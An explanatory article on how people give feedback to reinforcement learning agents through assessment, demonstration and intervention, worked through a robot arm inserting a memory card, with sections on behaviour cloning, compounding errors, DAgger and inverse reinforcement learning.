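# Human assessment, demonstration and intervention as forms of feedback for reinforcement learning agents

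## How reinforcement learning works and where people come in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and to control robots. Unlike a program trained by supervised learning, which learns from examples that a person has labelled with the correct answers, the agent receives no correct answers. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), names two distinguishing features of the method: the agent has to find good actions by trying them, and an action can affect rewards that arrive much later.

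In its simplest form, reinforcement learning needs no person once training has begun, because a computer calculates the reward and the agent practises alone. In many tasks, though, people supply part of what the agent learns from. The general term for this contribution is human feedback.

### The learning loop

One example of a reinforcement learning task is a robot arm pushing a memory card, already in its gripper, into its slot on a computer's motherboard. The arm must line the card up with the narrow openings on either side of the slot and then press down. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses a version of this task with a tolerance of about 2 millimetres and at most 400 steps per attempt. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a real arm to insert the card, and report in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that slightly too much force tilts it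 in the gripper, while too little leaves it short of the bottom. Each attempt is called an *episode*.

At each step the agent receives the *state*, the information it has about its environment at that moment. For the arm, this can include camera images, the position and speed of the gripper, and the forces acting on it. Strictly speaking, these are observations, because the true state also includes things the cameras can't see, such as the metal contacts once the card covers them. Practitioners commonly use "state" for the partial view as well.

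The agent then picks an *action*, here a small movement or rotation of the gripper, which a lower-level controller turns into motor commands. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, written π. A policy usually assigns probabilities, so that π(a|s) is the chance of taking action a in state s. In most current robot systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the numbers inside it.

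After the action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. For the memory card, the simplest reward is 1 when the card is fully in the slot and 0 at every other step. The loop then repeats from the new state.

### Return, value and advantage

Training aims at the total reward over the episode, the *return*, and not at the next reward alone. Designers usually *discount* later rewards, which means multiplying them by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

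G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the next action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.99, an arm that seats the card on the 50th step from now earns a return of about 0.61, and one that takes 200 steps earns about 0.14. Without discounting (γ = 1), both would earn 1, and training would not favour the quicker arm. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so every movement before the final press would have a return of 0.

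A reward that comes once, at the end, gives little direct guidance about any single movement. Most algorithms therefore estimate how much return to expect from each point along the way. They use three related quantities:

- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses this action too. It equals the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by the policy's probabilities.
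- The *advantage* A(s, a) is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe it as roughly how much better or worse an action is than the agent's performance under its current policy.

Suppose the card is touching the rim of the slot, a millimetre off to one side, and the arm has three possible actions: press down, shift sideways, or lift the card and try again. The policy mostly presses down early in training but later learns to shift sideways.

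| Action | Q | Early probability | Early advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press down | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.10 | −0.51 |
| Shift sideways | 0.80 | 0.30 | +0.39 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| Lift and try again | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.09 | 0.10 | −0.21 |

The early state value is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.41, and subtracting it from each Q gives the early advantages. The same calculation with the later probabilities gives a state value of 0.71. The example assumes that the policy changes only in this state and that the arm does not return to it, so the Q values do not change. Lifting the card therefore keeps the same Q, but its advantage goes from positive to negative because the policy it is compared with has improved. The advantage of shifting shrinks for the same reason. An action value and an advantage can give opposite impressions of the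 same movement, which matters when a person is judging it.

### How the estimates improve

The agent begins with guesses for these values and has to correct them from experience. One way is to wait until the episode ends and compare the guess with the actual return. *Temporal-difference learning* makes a correction after every step instead, with the estimate for the next state standing in for the rest of the episode. Sutton and Barto compare it to a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home, sits in a traffic jam after 25 minutes, and reckons on another 25. The commuter can raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes at once, without waiting to arrive. In symbols:

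V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is a small step size. The part in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*. If the arm shifts sideways from the early state above, receives no reward, and ends up in a well-aligned position with an estimated value of 0.85, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.85 − 0.41, or about +0.43. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the old state rises from 0.41 to about 0.45. Over many episodes, these corrections spread the value of the final reward backwards, from the last press to the alignment before it and eventually to the first approach.

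An *actor–critic* algorithm uses the same temporal-difference error to change behaviour. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value estimate. When the error is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes that action more likely in that state. When it is negative, the algorithm makes the action less likely. If the critic's values are accurate, the error averages out to the action's advantage over many tries, which is why the +0.43 in the example is close to the early advantage of shifting sideways, +0.39. Single tries vary around that average because the same movement does not always end in the same place.

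An agent has to try an action at least once to learn from its results. A robot arm that always repeats the best movement it has found so far will never discover a better one, so the agent must sometimes take actions that currently look worse, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Robot policies often add random variation to each movement instead. Exploration reduces reward in the short run, and when outcomes vary, the agent must try each action many times before its estimate of the action's value is reliable.

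Exploration becomes much harder when the reward is *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere. Suppose random movements seat the card once in 10,000 attempts and each failed attempt lasts 40 seconds. The arm would then need, on average, more than four days of nonstop practice to receive its first reward. If the critic's estimates all started at zero, every temporal-difference error before that reward would also be zero, so the agent would have learned nothing until then.

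### Learning from actions someone else chose

The actions an agent learns from need not be its own. In *off-policy learning*, one policy generates the behaviour while the algorithm improves another. Q-learning, the best-known example, corrects action values like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The formula doesn't depend on who chose action a or why. The action could have come from an older version of the policy, a conventional controller, or a person steering the arm by hand. Sutton and Barto list learning from a human expert's data among the uses of off-policy methods. But the data must at least occasionally include the actions the improved policy would take, because the agent can't correct its estimate for an action that is never tried. Off-policy methods also tend to have noisier estimates and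 converge more slowly than methods that learn only from the current policy's own actions.

Off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old experience. A *replay buffer* stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and the algorithm repeatedly draws random batches from it. A single successful insertion can then contribute to many updates, which matters a great deal for a physical arm because it can't practice faster than real time. Drawing at random also makes learning more stable by breaking up the long runs of nearly identical steps that a robot produces. Designers can also add a person's actions to the buffer, alongside the agent's own.

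### Why designers bring people in

Some tasks need no human feedback. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go by reinforcement learning with no human guidance beyond the rules. But Go is an unusually convenient task, more so than the memory card, because its rules define winning exactly, a computer can play enormous numbers of games, even clumsy play ends with a winner, and a lost game damages nothing.

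Rewarding a robot for inserting a card into a slot is difficult, even though the goal is clear, because the robot has no built-in sensor to detect when the card is fully in. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into successes and failures, on examples that people had collected by steering the robot. In *Event2Reward*, a human operator decides whether an insertion counts as a success. A classifier that wrongly reported success on one image in a hundred would probably do so at least once during a 400-step attempt, and the agent would learn to repeat whatever had triggered the false report. Many other tasks lack even a clear goal. It is hard to write a formula for tidying a room well, or for driving in a way that passengers find comfortable, though most people can recognise both.

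Rewarding partial progress can make matters worse. Partial insertion is common in this task, according to *PAKT* (2026), so a designer might reward the arm at every step with the fraction of the card inserted, plus 1 for finishing, which ends the episode. An arm that held the card nine-tenths of the way in for 100 steps would then collect a discounted return of about 57. Inserting the card fully at once would return only 2, made up of 1 for full depth and 1 for finishing. The agent would therefore learn to stop just short of the goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and to put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. They also note that designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error, watching what the agent does, judging it by their own criteria and adjusting the formula. Human judgement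 is therefore part of the process even when the finished reward is entirely automatic, and asking people for such judgements directly is a natural next step.

A correct reward does not help an agent that never reaches it. The sparse reward for the memory card is correct because only a seated card earns it, but random movement may not seat the card in any practical amount of time. A person who can already do the task can move the arm to the rewarded state in seconds, or out of a position where it is stuck. The off-policy methods described above can then learn from those movements, even though the agent would not have chosen them.

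Trial and error can also damage equipment. An untrained policy will press a misaligned card against the board, and the agent can learn that this is a mistake only by doing it. Many projects train in simulation first to avoid the damage, but simulation works less well where the outcome depends on physical details that are hard to model, such as the contact between a card and a tight slot. Engineers can also limit the force that the arm's controller will apply, as Luo and colleagues did. This makes random movement tolerable, but the limit applies equally to a gentle push in the right place and one in the wrong place. A person watching the arm can often tell which it will be and act before the contact happens.

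People give feedback to a reinforcement learning agent in three ways. In *assessment*, a person judges behaviour the agent chose, for example by scoring an attempted insertion. In *demonstration*, a person does the task, perhaps by steering the arm, and the agent learns from the recording. In *intervention*, a person watches the agent and blocks or replaces its action when something is going wrong.

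## What separates assessment, demonstration and intervention

The three channels differ most visibly in who controls the agent while the person gives feedback. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) classifies them by this difference. In demonstration, the person has full control. In intervention, the person and the agent share control, with the agent acting until the person takes over. In assessment, the agent keeps control and the person only reacts to what it does. The paper's "cycle" is a proposed order of teaching that begins with demonstration and ends with the agent practising alone.

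An observer can usually apply this test to a robot arm by asking whose command moved the gripper. Shared control takes several forms, though. Waytowich and colleagues describe a person who steps in when the agent is about to enter a catastrophic state, but people also step in for milder reasons. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks tended to take over when its progress had stalled. The robot can also prompt the intervention, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the robot's requests for help from takeovers that the person starts.

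Other researchers sort feedback along more dimensions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers, among other things, how many items the person judges at once and whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts demonstrations, which are absolute and often span a whole episode, with corrections, which are relative to what the agent did and span a few steps. These schemes describe an interface more precisely than the control test does, but they do not produce a short list of channels. The differences that the control test misses are mostly in what each record contains, which states it covers and what is required of the person.

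### Content, coverage and demands

A demonstration records an action that the person considers good in a given state. An intervention records an action that the person considers better than the agent's, or just a veto if the person only blocks the agent. An assessment records a verdict without giving an alternative. The person can be wrong in all three. In *Q-OIL*, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance, so a correction is noisy evidence about which action is better.

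Demonstrations cover the states the person reaches, while assessments cover the states the agent reaches. Interventions start in a state the agent has reached and show how the person gets out of it. Coverage matters because a policy needs guidance in the states it will visit, which may differ from those a skilled person visits.

Demonstration usually requires the most skill, since the person has to perform the task through the robot's controls, but they can set the pace and discard a bad attempt. Intervention requires quick reactions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) rule out *HG-DAgger*, their method for learning from takeovers, wherever the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. Intervention may require less skill at the task itself. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had overseers block disastrous moves in Atari video games. They chose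 disasters that a player could avoid at the last moment, so the overseers had to recognise when a disaster was imminent but did not have to play well.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that assessment requires the trainer to judge the task accurately but not necessarily to perform it. When the trainer scores the agent live, the learner has to match each score to a particular action, which Waytowich and colleagues note is difficult when the agent acts faster than people can react. A trainer who judges a finished recording doesn't have to respond immediately.

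| | Demonstration | Intervention | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agent | The person | The agent, until the person blocks or takes over | The agent |
| Content of a record | An action the person considers good | A veto, or an action the person considers better now | A score, label or preference |
| States covered | Those the person reaches | Those where the agent gets into trouble, and the way out | Those the agent reaches |
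| Skill required | Performing the task through the robot's controls | Foreseeing trouble and, in a takeover, steering out of it | Recognising good behaviour |
| Timing required | The person sets the pace | Before the mistake does harm | Soon after the action for live scores, any time for recordings |

### One insertion, stored three ways

The memory-card task shows how much the stored data differ. Suppose each episode starts with the card above the slot and slightly to one side (state A). The card may then touch the rim a millimetre off-centre (B), line up with the slot (C), sit fully in the slot (D) or tilt in the gripper (E). Real episodes contain many small steps, but here each movement counts as one. The arm follows the early policy from the previous section, which mostly presses down in state B.

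In a demonstration, the person steers the arm with a 3D mouse, lines the card up before it touches anything, and presses. The system that Luo and colleagues built would store two records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state:

- (A, lower and shift sideways, 0, C)
- (C, press down, 1, D)

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to learn a policy from demonstrations, and it needs only the state and action from each demonstration. State B appears in neither record because this person never touched the rim.

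In an intervention, the arm starts on its own and lowers the card onto the rim. The person expects it to press, takes over, shifts the card into line, and hands control back. The arm then presses the card in:

- (A, lower, 0, B), from the arm
- (B, shift sideways, 0, C), from the person
- (C, press down, 1, D), from the arm

Luo and colleagues keep two replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for experience gathered during training. All three records go into the training buffer, and the person's record also goes into the demonstration buffer, which usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The algorithm draws half of every batch from each buffer, so the person's few steps have disproportionate influence.

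Other systems would keep different parts of the same event. Kelly and colleagues would add only (B, shift sideways) to their training data. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) records the state, the robot's action, the human's action and the next state at every step, and leaves the human's action undefined when the person does nothing. Its middle record would be (B, press down, shift sideways, C), which includes the press even though the robot never carried it out. Saunders and colleagues stored the state, the action the agent proposed, and whether the overseer blocked it. If an overseer had blocked the press, their middle record would be (B, press down, blocked).

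In an assessment, nobody stops the arm. It lowers the card onto the rim, presses, and tilts the card in the gripper. A person who scored each movement might leave these records:

- (A, lower, +1)
- (B, press down, −1)

A person who judged only the whole attempt would leave a single record, containing the sequence from A through B to E and the label "failure". The record would include the bad press and its result, but the card would end up tilted, and the data would contain no example of shifting sideways. The low score would make the agent less likely to press, but the agent would still have to find out by trial which other action works.

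### Borderline cases

An expert can name the right action in every state the agent visits without taking control. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, DAgger. In the procedure described in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a mixture of the expert's and the learner's policies chooses the actions, the expert labels the resulting states, and the expert's share falls towards zero over time. Once it reaches zero, the labels would count as assessments under the control test. But they have the content of demonstrations, since a typical record would pair a state with an action, as in (B, shift sideways). They are best described as demonstrated actions in the agent's own states.

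Lack of control can also make these labels worse. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer well only when they feel the vehicle respond, and that a person whose commands take effect only some of the time, or never, receives poor feedback. In their driving simulation, the expert's share of control under DAgger started at 85% and shrank after each round. Learning became unstable in the later rounds, and they suggest that worsening labels were the cause.

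Blocking an agent's action and penalizing the agent for it combines intervention with assessment. Saunders and colleagues replaced the agent's dangerous action with a safe one, which is an intervention, and gave the agent a negative reward for proposing the dangerous one, which is an assessment. Some algorithms keep only the assessment. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, RLIF, that turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward and does not assume that the person's steering was nearly optimal. *RLIF* (2023) justifies this by noting that a person may recognize that a robot is choosing badly without being able to do the task either. The person intervened, but the algorithm learns from the event much as it would from a bad score, so it helps to classify the person's act and the algorithm's use of it separately.

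A success label at the end of an episode is an assessment if the agent acted alone. The operator in *Event2Reward* who decides whether an insertion counts gives this kind of feedback. If a person took over halfway, the label applies to their joint performance, and an algorithm that credits the agent with all of it will overrate the agent's part. The images that people collected for Luo and colleagues' success classifier instead serve to define the reward before learning begins. They typically include about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and take around five minutes to gather. Their labels describe states, such as a card fully in its slot, rather than anything the agent chose to do.

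Waytowich and colleagues class comparisons as evaluation because the agent was in control in both of the clips a person chooses between. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, likewise describes comparisons as a way to give feedback without controlling the system. A comparison gives only a relative judgement, so the better of two clips may still show a failed insertion. If a person made one of the clips by improving on the robot's attempt, the comparison also contains a demonstration.

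Advice on the next action, such as "shift sideways", arrives before the agent acts. Advice the agent must obey is an intervention through a slower interface, while advice it may ignore leaves it in control and resembles a DAgger label. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compares the information in advice with that in a verdict. Naming one of n actions provides log₂ n bits, while "right" or "wrong" provides one. With the three actions available in state B, advice is worth about 1.6 bits. With two actions the difference disappears, because calling one wrong identifies the other as right.

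Bignold and colleagues compared advice with evaluation in a simulated task, with ten participants giving each kind of feedback. Those who advised were more accurate, kept helping for longer and gave more input per episode than those who evaluated, even though advice requires the person to know a good action. The groups were small, and the result may not extend to tasks where the right action is hard to name. *CueLearner* (2025) tests a form of feedback between the two, in which the person indicates how to improve an action without specifying the best one.

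A supervisor's silence is the hardest case, because the person does nothing at all. Saunders and colleagues stored it as the label "not blocked". *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that treats states without a takeover as good, and counts states as bad from shortly before a takeover begins until shortly before it ends. Read this way, silence is an assessment that comes free with supervision. How much it is worth depends on how readily the person would have acted. Korkmaz and Bıyık model the chance of a takeover as

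P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄ − c)

Here a is the action the person would take, Q̄ is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability.

If a person would shift sideways in state B, their action is worth 0.80. The early policy averages 0.41 there and the later one 0.71. With c = 0.5, the formula gives a 46% chance of a takeover under the early policy and 34% under the later one, provided the person knows what to expect from each policy. The chance that the person stays silent rises only from 54% to 66%, so one silent step is weak evidence that the policy has improved.

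Silence is also not evidence of approval when the person is distracted or when only the robot can start a handover. When people give scores, silence is ambiguous in another way. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a training strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising an action once the agent has adopted it. The trainer is still satisfied with the action, so an algorithm that treated the missing praise as indifference would be wrong.

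### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a rival to sorting feedback into channels. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less rationally, from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two clips on a screen, or implicit, like all the ways a person could have steered the arm. Their formula for the probability of a choice is

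P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

C is the set of options, c* is the one the person picked, and the sum runs over every option c in C. The function ψ, called the *grounding*, maps each option to a trajectory, which is a path of states and actions for the robot. r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of that trajectory, or the expected total if the option could lead to several trajectories. β describes how reliably the person picks better options. The choice is random when β = 0, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is large.

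The formula models someone who settles for a good enough choice. Jeon and colleagues show that if a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, the formula gives the probabilities that assume the least beyond that fact.

A single-action version of the formula uses action values in place of trajectory rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations this way. In state B, with values of 0.20 for pressing, 0.80 for shifting and 0.50 for lifting, a person with β = 5 would shift 79% of the time, lift 18% and press 4%. The learner infers the reward function from the person's choice. It calculates how probable that choice would be under each candidate reward function, then uses Bayes' rule to favour the candidates that make it likely.

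Each channel has its own options and grounding:

- For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed, and the grounding leaves them unchanged.
- For an intervention by physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given the robot. The grounding bends the robot's planned path smoothly to fit each push. For an off switch, the options are to press it, which leaves the robot standing still for the rest of the episode, or to let the planned path continue.
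- For an assessment by comparison, the options are the two clips. For praise and punishment, praise stands for what the robot did and punishment for what the person had expected it to do.

Under the simple reward for the memory card, a stopped arm earns 0 and the early policy earns 0.41 on average from state B. With β = 5, the formula therefore gives only an 11% chance that a person would switch the arm off there. If someone does, the learner should shift towards reward functions with a penalty that the simple one lacks, such as one for damaging the board.

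A shared formula also lets a learner combine channels by multiplying the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback. The choice of channel can be informative too. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. Its supervisor could correct its path or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, the supervisor tended to switch the robot off, and a robot that considered the rejected corrections learned more about the danger of lava. This reasoning misled the robot when the supervisor chose between the two channels at random.

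These inferences depend on knowing which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated learners that were wrong about those options. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of error they tested, so many mistakes were harmless, but the average loss for one type was about 2.1, compared with 0.2 or less for the two most similar types. In the worst cases, the person chose the best option from a poor set, but that option was the worst in the set the robot assumed, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. Something similar could happen with the memory card if a person steers slowly because the 3D mouse is awkward. A learner that assumes full speed was available may conclude that slowness is desirable.

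The learner's model of human error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. The learner's inferences were far worse when it wrongly assumed that people followed the noisy-choice formula than when it knew their biases.

Even with the right options and the right model of the person, the formula covers only what feedback reveals about the reward, not how feedback affects the robot and its surroundings. A block and a bad score can both show that the person objects to pressing in state B, but only the block keeps the card from tilting. When Saunders and colleagues gave agents the penalty without the block, the agents continued to cause catastrophes in all three games.

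The formula also leaves out which states the agent visits. Jeon and colleagues didn't aim to cover this, since they set out to explain how a robot can infer a reward, but in robot learning, changing which states the agent visits can be the main reason to involve a person. Once Luo and colleagues have trained their success classifier, for example, the learner no longer needs to infer what people want. The person's sideways shift in state B adds nothing to the reward, but it takes the arm to state C, where a single press seats the card.

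## What demonstrations teach an agent and where they fail

An algorithm can use a demonstration in three ways. *Behaviour cloning* trains an agent to copy the person's actions, which requires only the recorded states and actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward the person seemed to be pursuing, then trains an agent to maximise it. This also requires a way to work out where other actions would have led. An off-policy learner can put the recording in its replay buffer and learn from it as if it were the agent's own experience, provided every recorded step has a reward.

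### Copying the person's actions

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for its state. When the actions are discrete, training usually minimises the *log loss*, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded state-action pairs. A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The loss does not depend on reward or on what happens after the action.

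Cloning is widely used in robotics, usually with *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-policy project since 2023 has used action chunking.

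### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program will be used on examples similar to those it trained on. An agent that imitates demonstrations breaks this assumption because its actions determine which states it encounters next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

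Take an episode of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose the clone disagrees with the demonstrator, whom this literature calls the expert, in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The bound follows from two observations:

- Until its first disagreement, the clone passes through the same states as the expert. The chance that it disagrees at some point is therefore at most the sum of its error rates over all the steps, which is Tε.
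- After a disagreement, the clone may enter states that no demonstration covers. At worst it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T.

Multiplying the two gives

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone has at most a 10% chance of going wrong and loses at most 100 when it does, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. If the error rate is the same at every step and the clone never recovers, the extra cost is about 4.9, because late mistakes leave fewer steps to lose. It reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the bound to 40.

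In the memory-card example, the demonstration went from state A (above the slot) to C (lined up) to D (seated). A clone that lowers the card slightly too soon ends up in state B (on the rim), where it has no example to follow. Because B may look almost the same as C to a camera, the clone may press on the card, as it learned to do in C.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

DAgger, in which an expert names the right action in the states the learner visits, collects examples where the clone needs them. After each round, the learner adds the new labels to all its earlier data and retrains on the whole set, hence the full name, Dataset Aggregation. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that

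J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the *learner* visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1, the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for cloning.

That improvement depends on u, which is small when the expert can get back on course within a few steps. When one mistake ruins the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound then returns to 10. In the memory card task, touching the rim adds one movement, while tilting the card in the gripper ruins the attempt.

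The comparison also assumes that the learner can reach an error rate of 0.001 in its own states, which may be harder than reaching it in the expert's because the learner's states are more varied. The guarantee applies to the best policy found over many rounds. Its bound grows roughly in proportion to uT, plus an extra term that shrinks as the rounds continue.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well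 before reaching them, so the clone had no examples of getting free.

### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given, but in practice designers want to know how much an agent loses after learning from n demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which this loss does not depend on the task's length.

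Their proof considers whole episodes. Let R be the largest total reward an episode can pay. A clone loses at most R times the chance that it disagrees with the expert anywhere in the episode. Training with the log loss keeps this chance low however long the episode is, because a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere gives a low probability to some of the recorded actions. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and with J now standing for reward instead of cost, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

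J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With 1,000 candidate policies, R = 1 and 95% confidence, about 850 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether the task takes 100 steps or 400. A neural network can represent vastly more policies than that, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for choosing a number of demonstrations.

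The result has several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as almost all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, the loss grows with the task's length again.
- The total reward must not grow with length. A seated memory card pays 1 however long it takes, but if every step can pay 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T.

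Under these conditions, no method improves on cloning in general, even one that can query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's loss did not grow as the tasks got longer. Human demonstrators vary more than these experts, and when an expert's actions vary, the upper bound on the clone's loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

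### Where the conditions fail

A robot often cannot represent its demonstrator's policy, because the person sees and feels things that the robot's sensors miss. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar gap by giving the expert the full state of a walking body and the learner only its last three observations. Imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as motor noise increased.

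Questioning the expert can help with this problem. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can ask the expert about the states it reaches needs to represent only the expert's action values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They also prove that, in general, recordings alone are not enough to make this possible. In their tests, questioning the expert helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

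Demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and a stray one otherwise, and studies what an agent needs to match that person's performance without the slips. If the agent learns only from recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − η) with every step. If 5% of actions are slips, that multiplies the number by about 190 for a 100-step task and by about 900 million for a 400-step one. The reason is clearest in a task where any slip leads away from the good path, because only 0.6% of the 100-step recordings would then follow that path to the end. If the same person instead labels the states the agent itself reaches, still with slips, the requirement grows only with the square of the task's length.

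The argument of Foster and colleagues requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time, but a clone controlling a robot arm almost never reproduces a continuous movement exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's errors can then grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system that would settle by itself after a disturbance. On a simulated system they designed to be hard, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

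This is a worst case. The walking task of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. The proof covers smooth policies that choose each movement from the current state alone, with at most simple random noise. Action chunking and policies with more complex randomness can avoid exponential growth, but no method that learns only from recordings avoids it in every unstable system. Rounding movements to a fixed set of steps makes exact agreement possible, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that this adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

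Compounding errors explain only some of the failures in practice. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did, which suggests that the demonstrators were reacting with a delay. Policies that acted on an old observation did at least as well as policies that used action chunks. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. Some of the other failures came from copying an expert whose actions depended on more than the current state. Those policies kept repeating the same alignment, and expert corrections did not eliminate the problem.

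The comparison with DAgger also depends on how one measures the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. In their method, the expert labels a single state from each run. This has a better guarantee than cloning if labelling a state takes well under R/u times as much work as recording a step, where R is the most reward a run can earn and u is the most a single mistake can lose. If success earns 1 and no single mistake loses more than 0.1, a label can take several times as much work as a recorded step and still be worthwhile. On several of four simulated movement tasks, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states. However, the experts were trained networks, which can label an isolated state more easily than a person can.

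### Inferring the reward behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks that people can perform but find hard to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades off different aims. A learned reward can also remain useful when the environment changes. An agent can use it to work out how to seat the card on a different motherboard, while a copied movement may miss the slot.

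The learner looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best available. In every demonstrated state, the person's action must have at least as high a value as any alternative:

Q(s, demonstrated action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

A given policy is usually optimal under many different reward functions. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), describe the full set of these functions and treat its size as a central problem.

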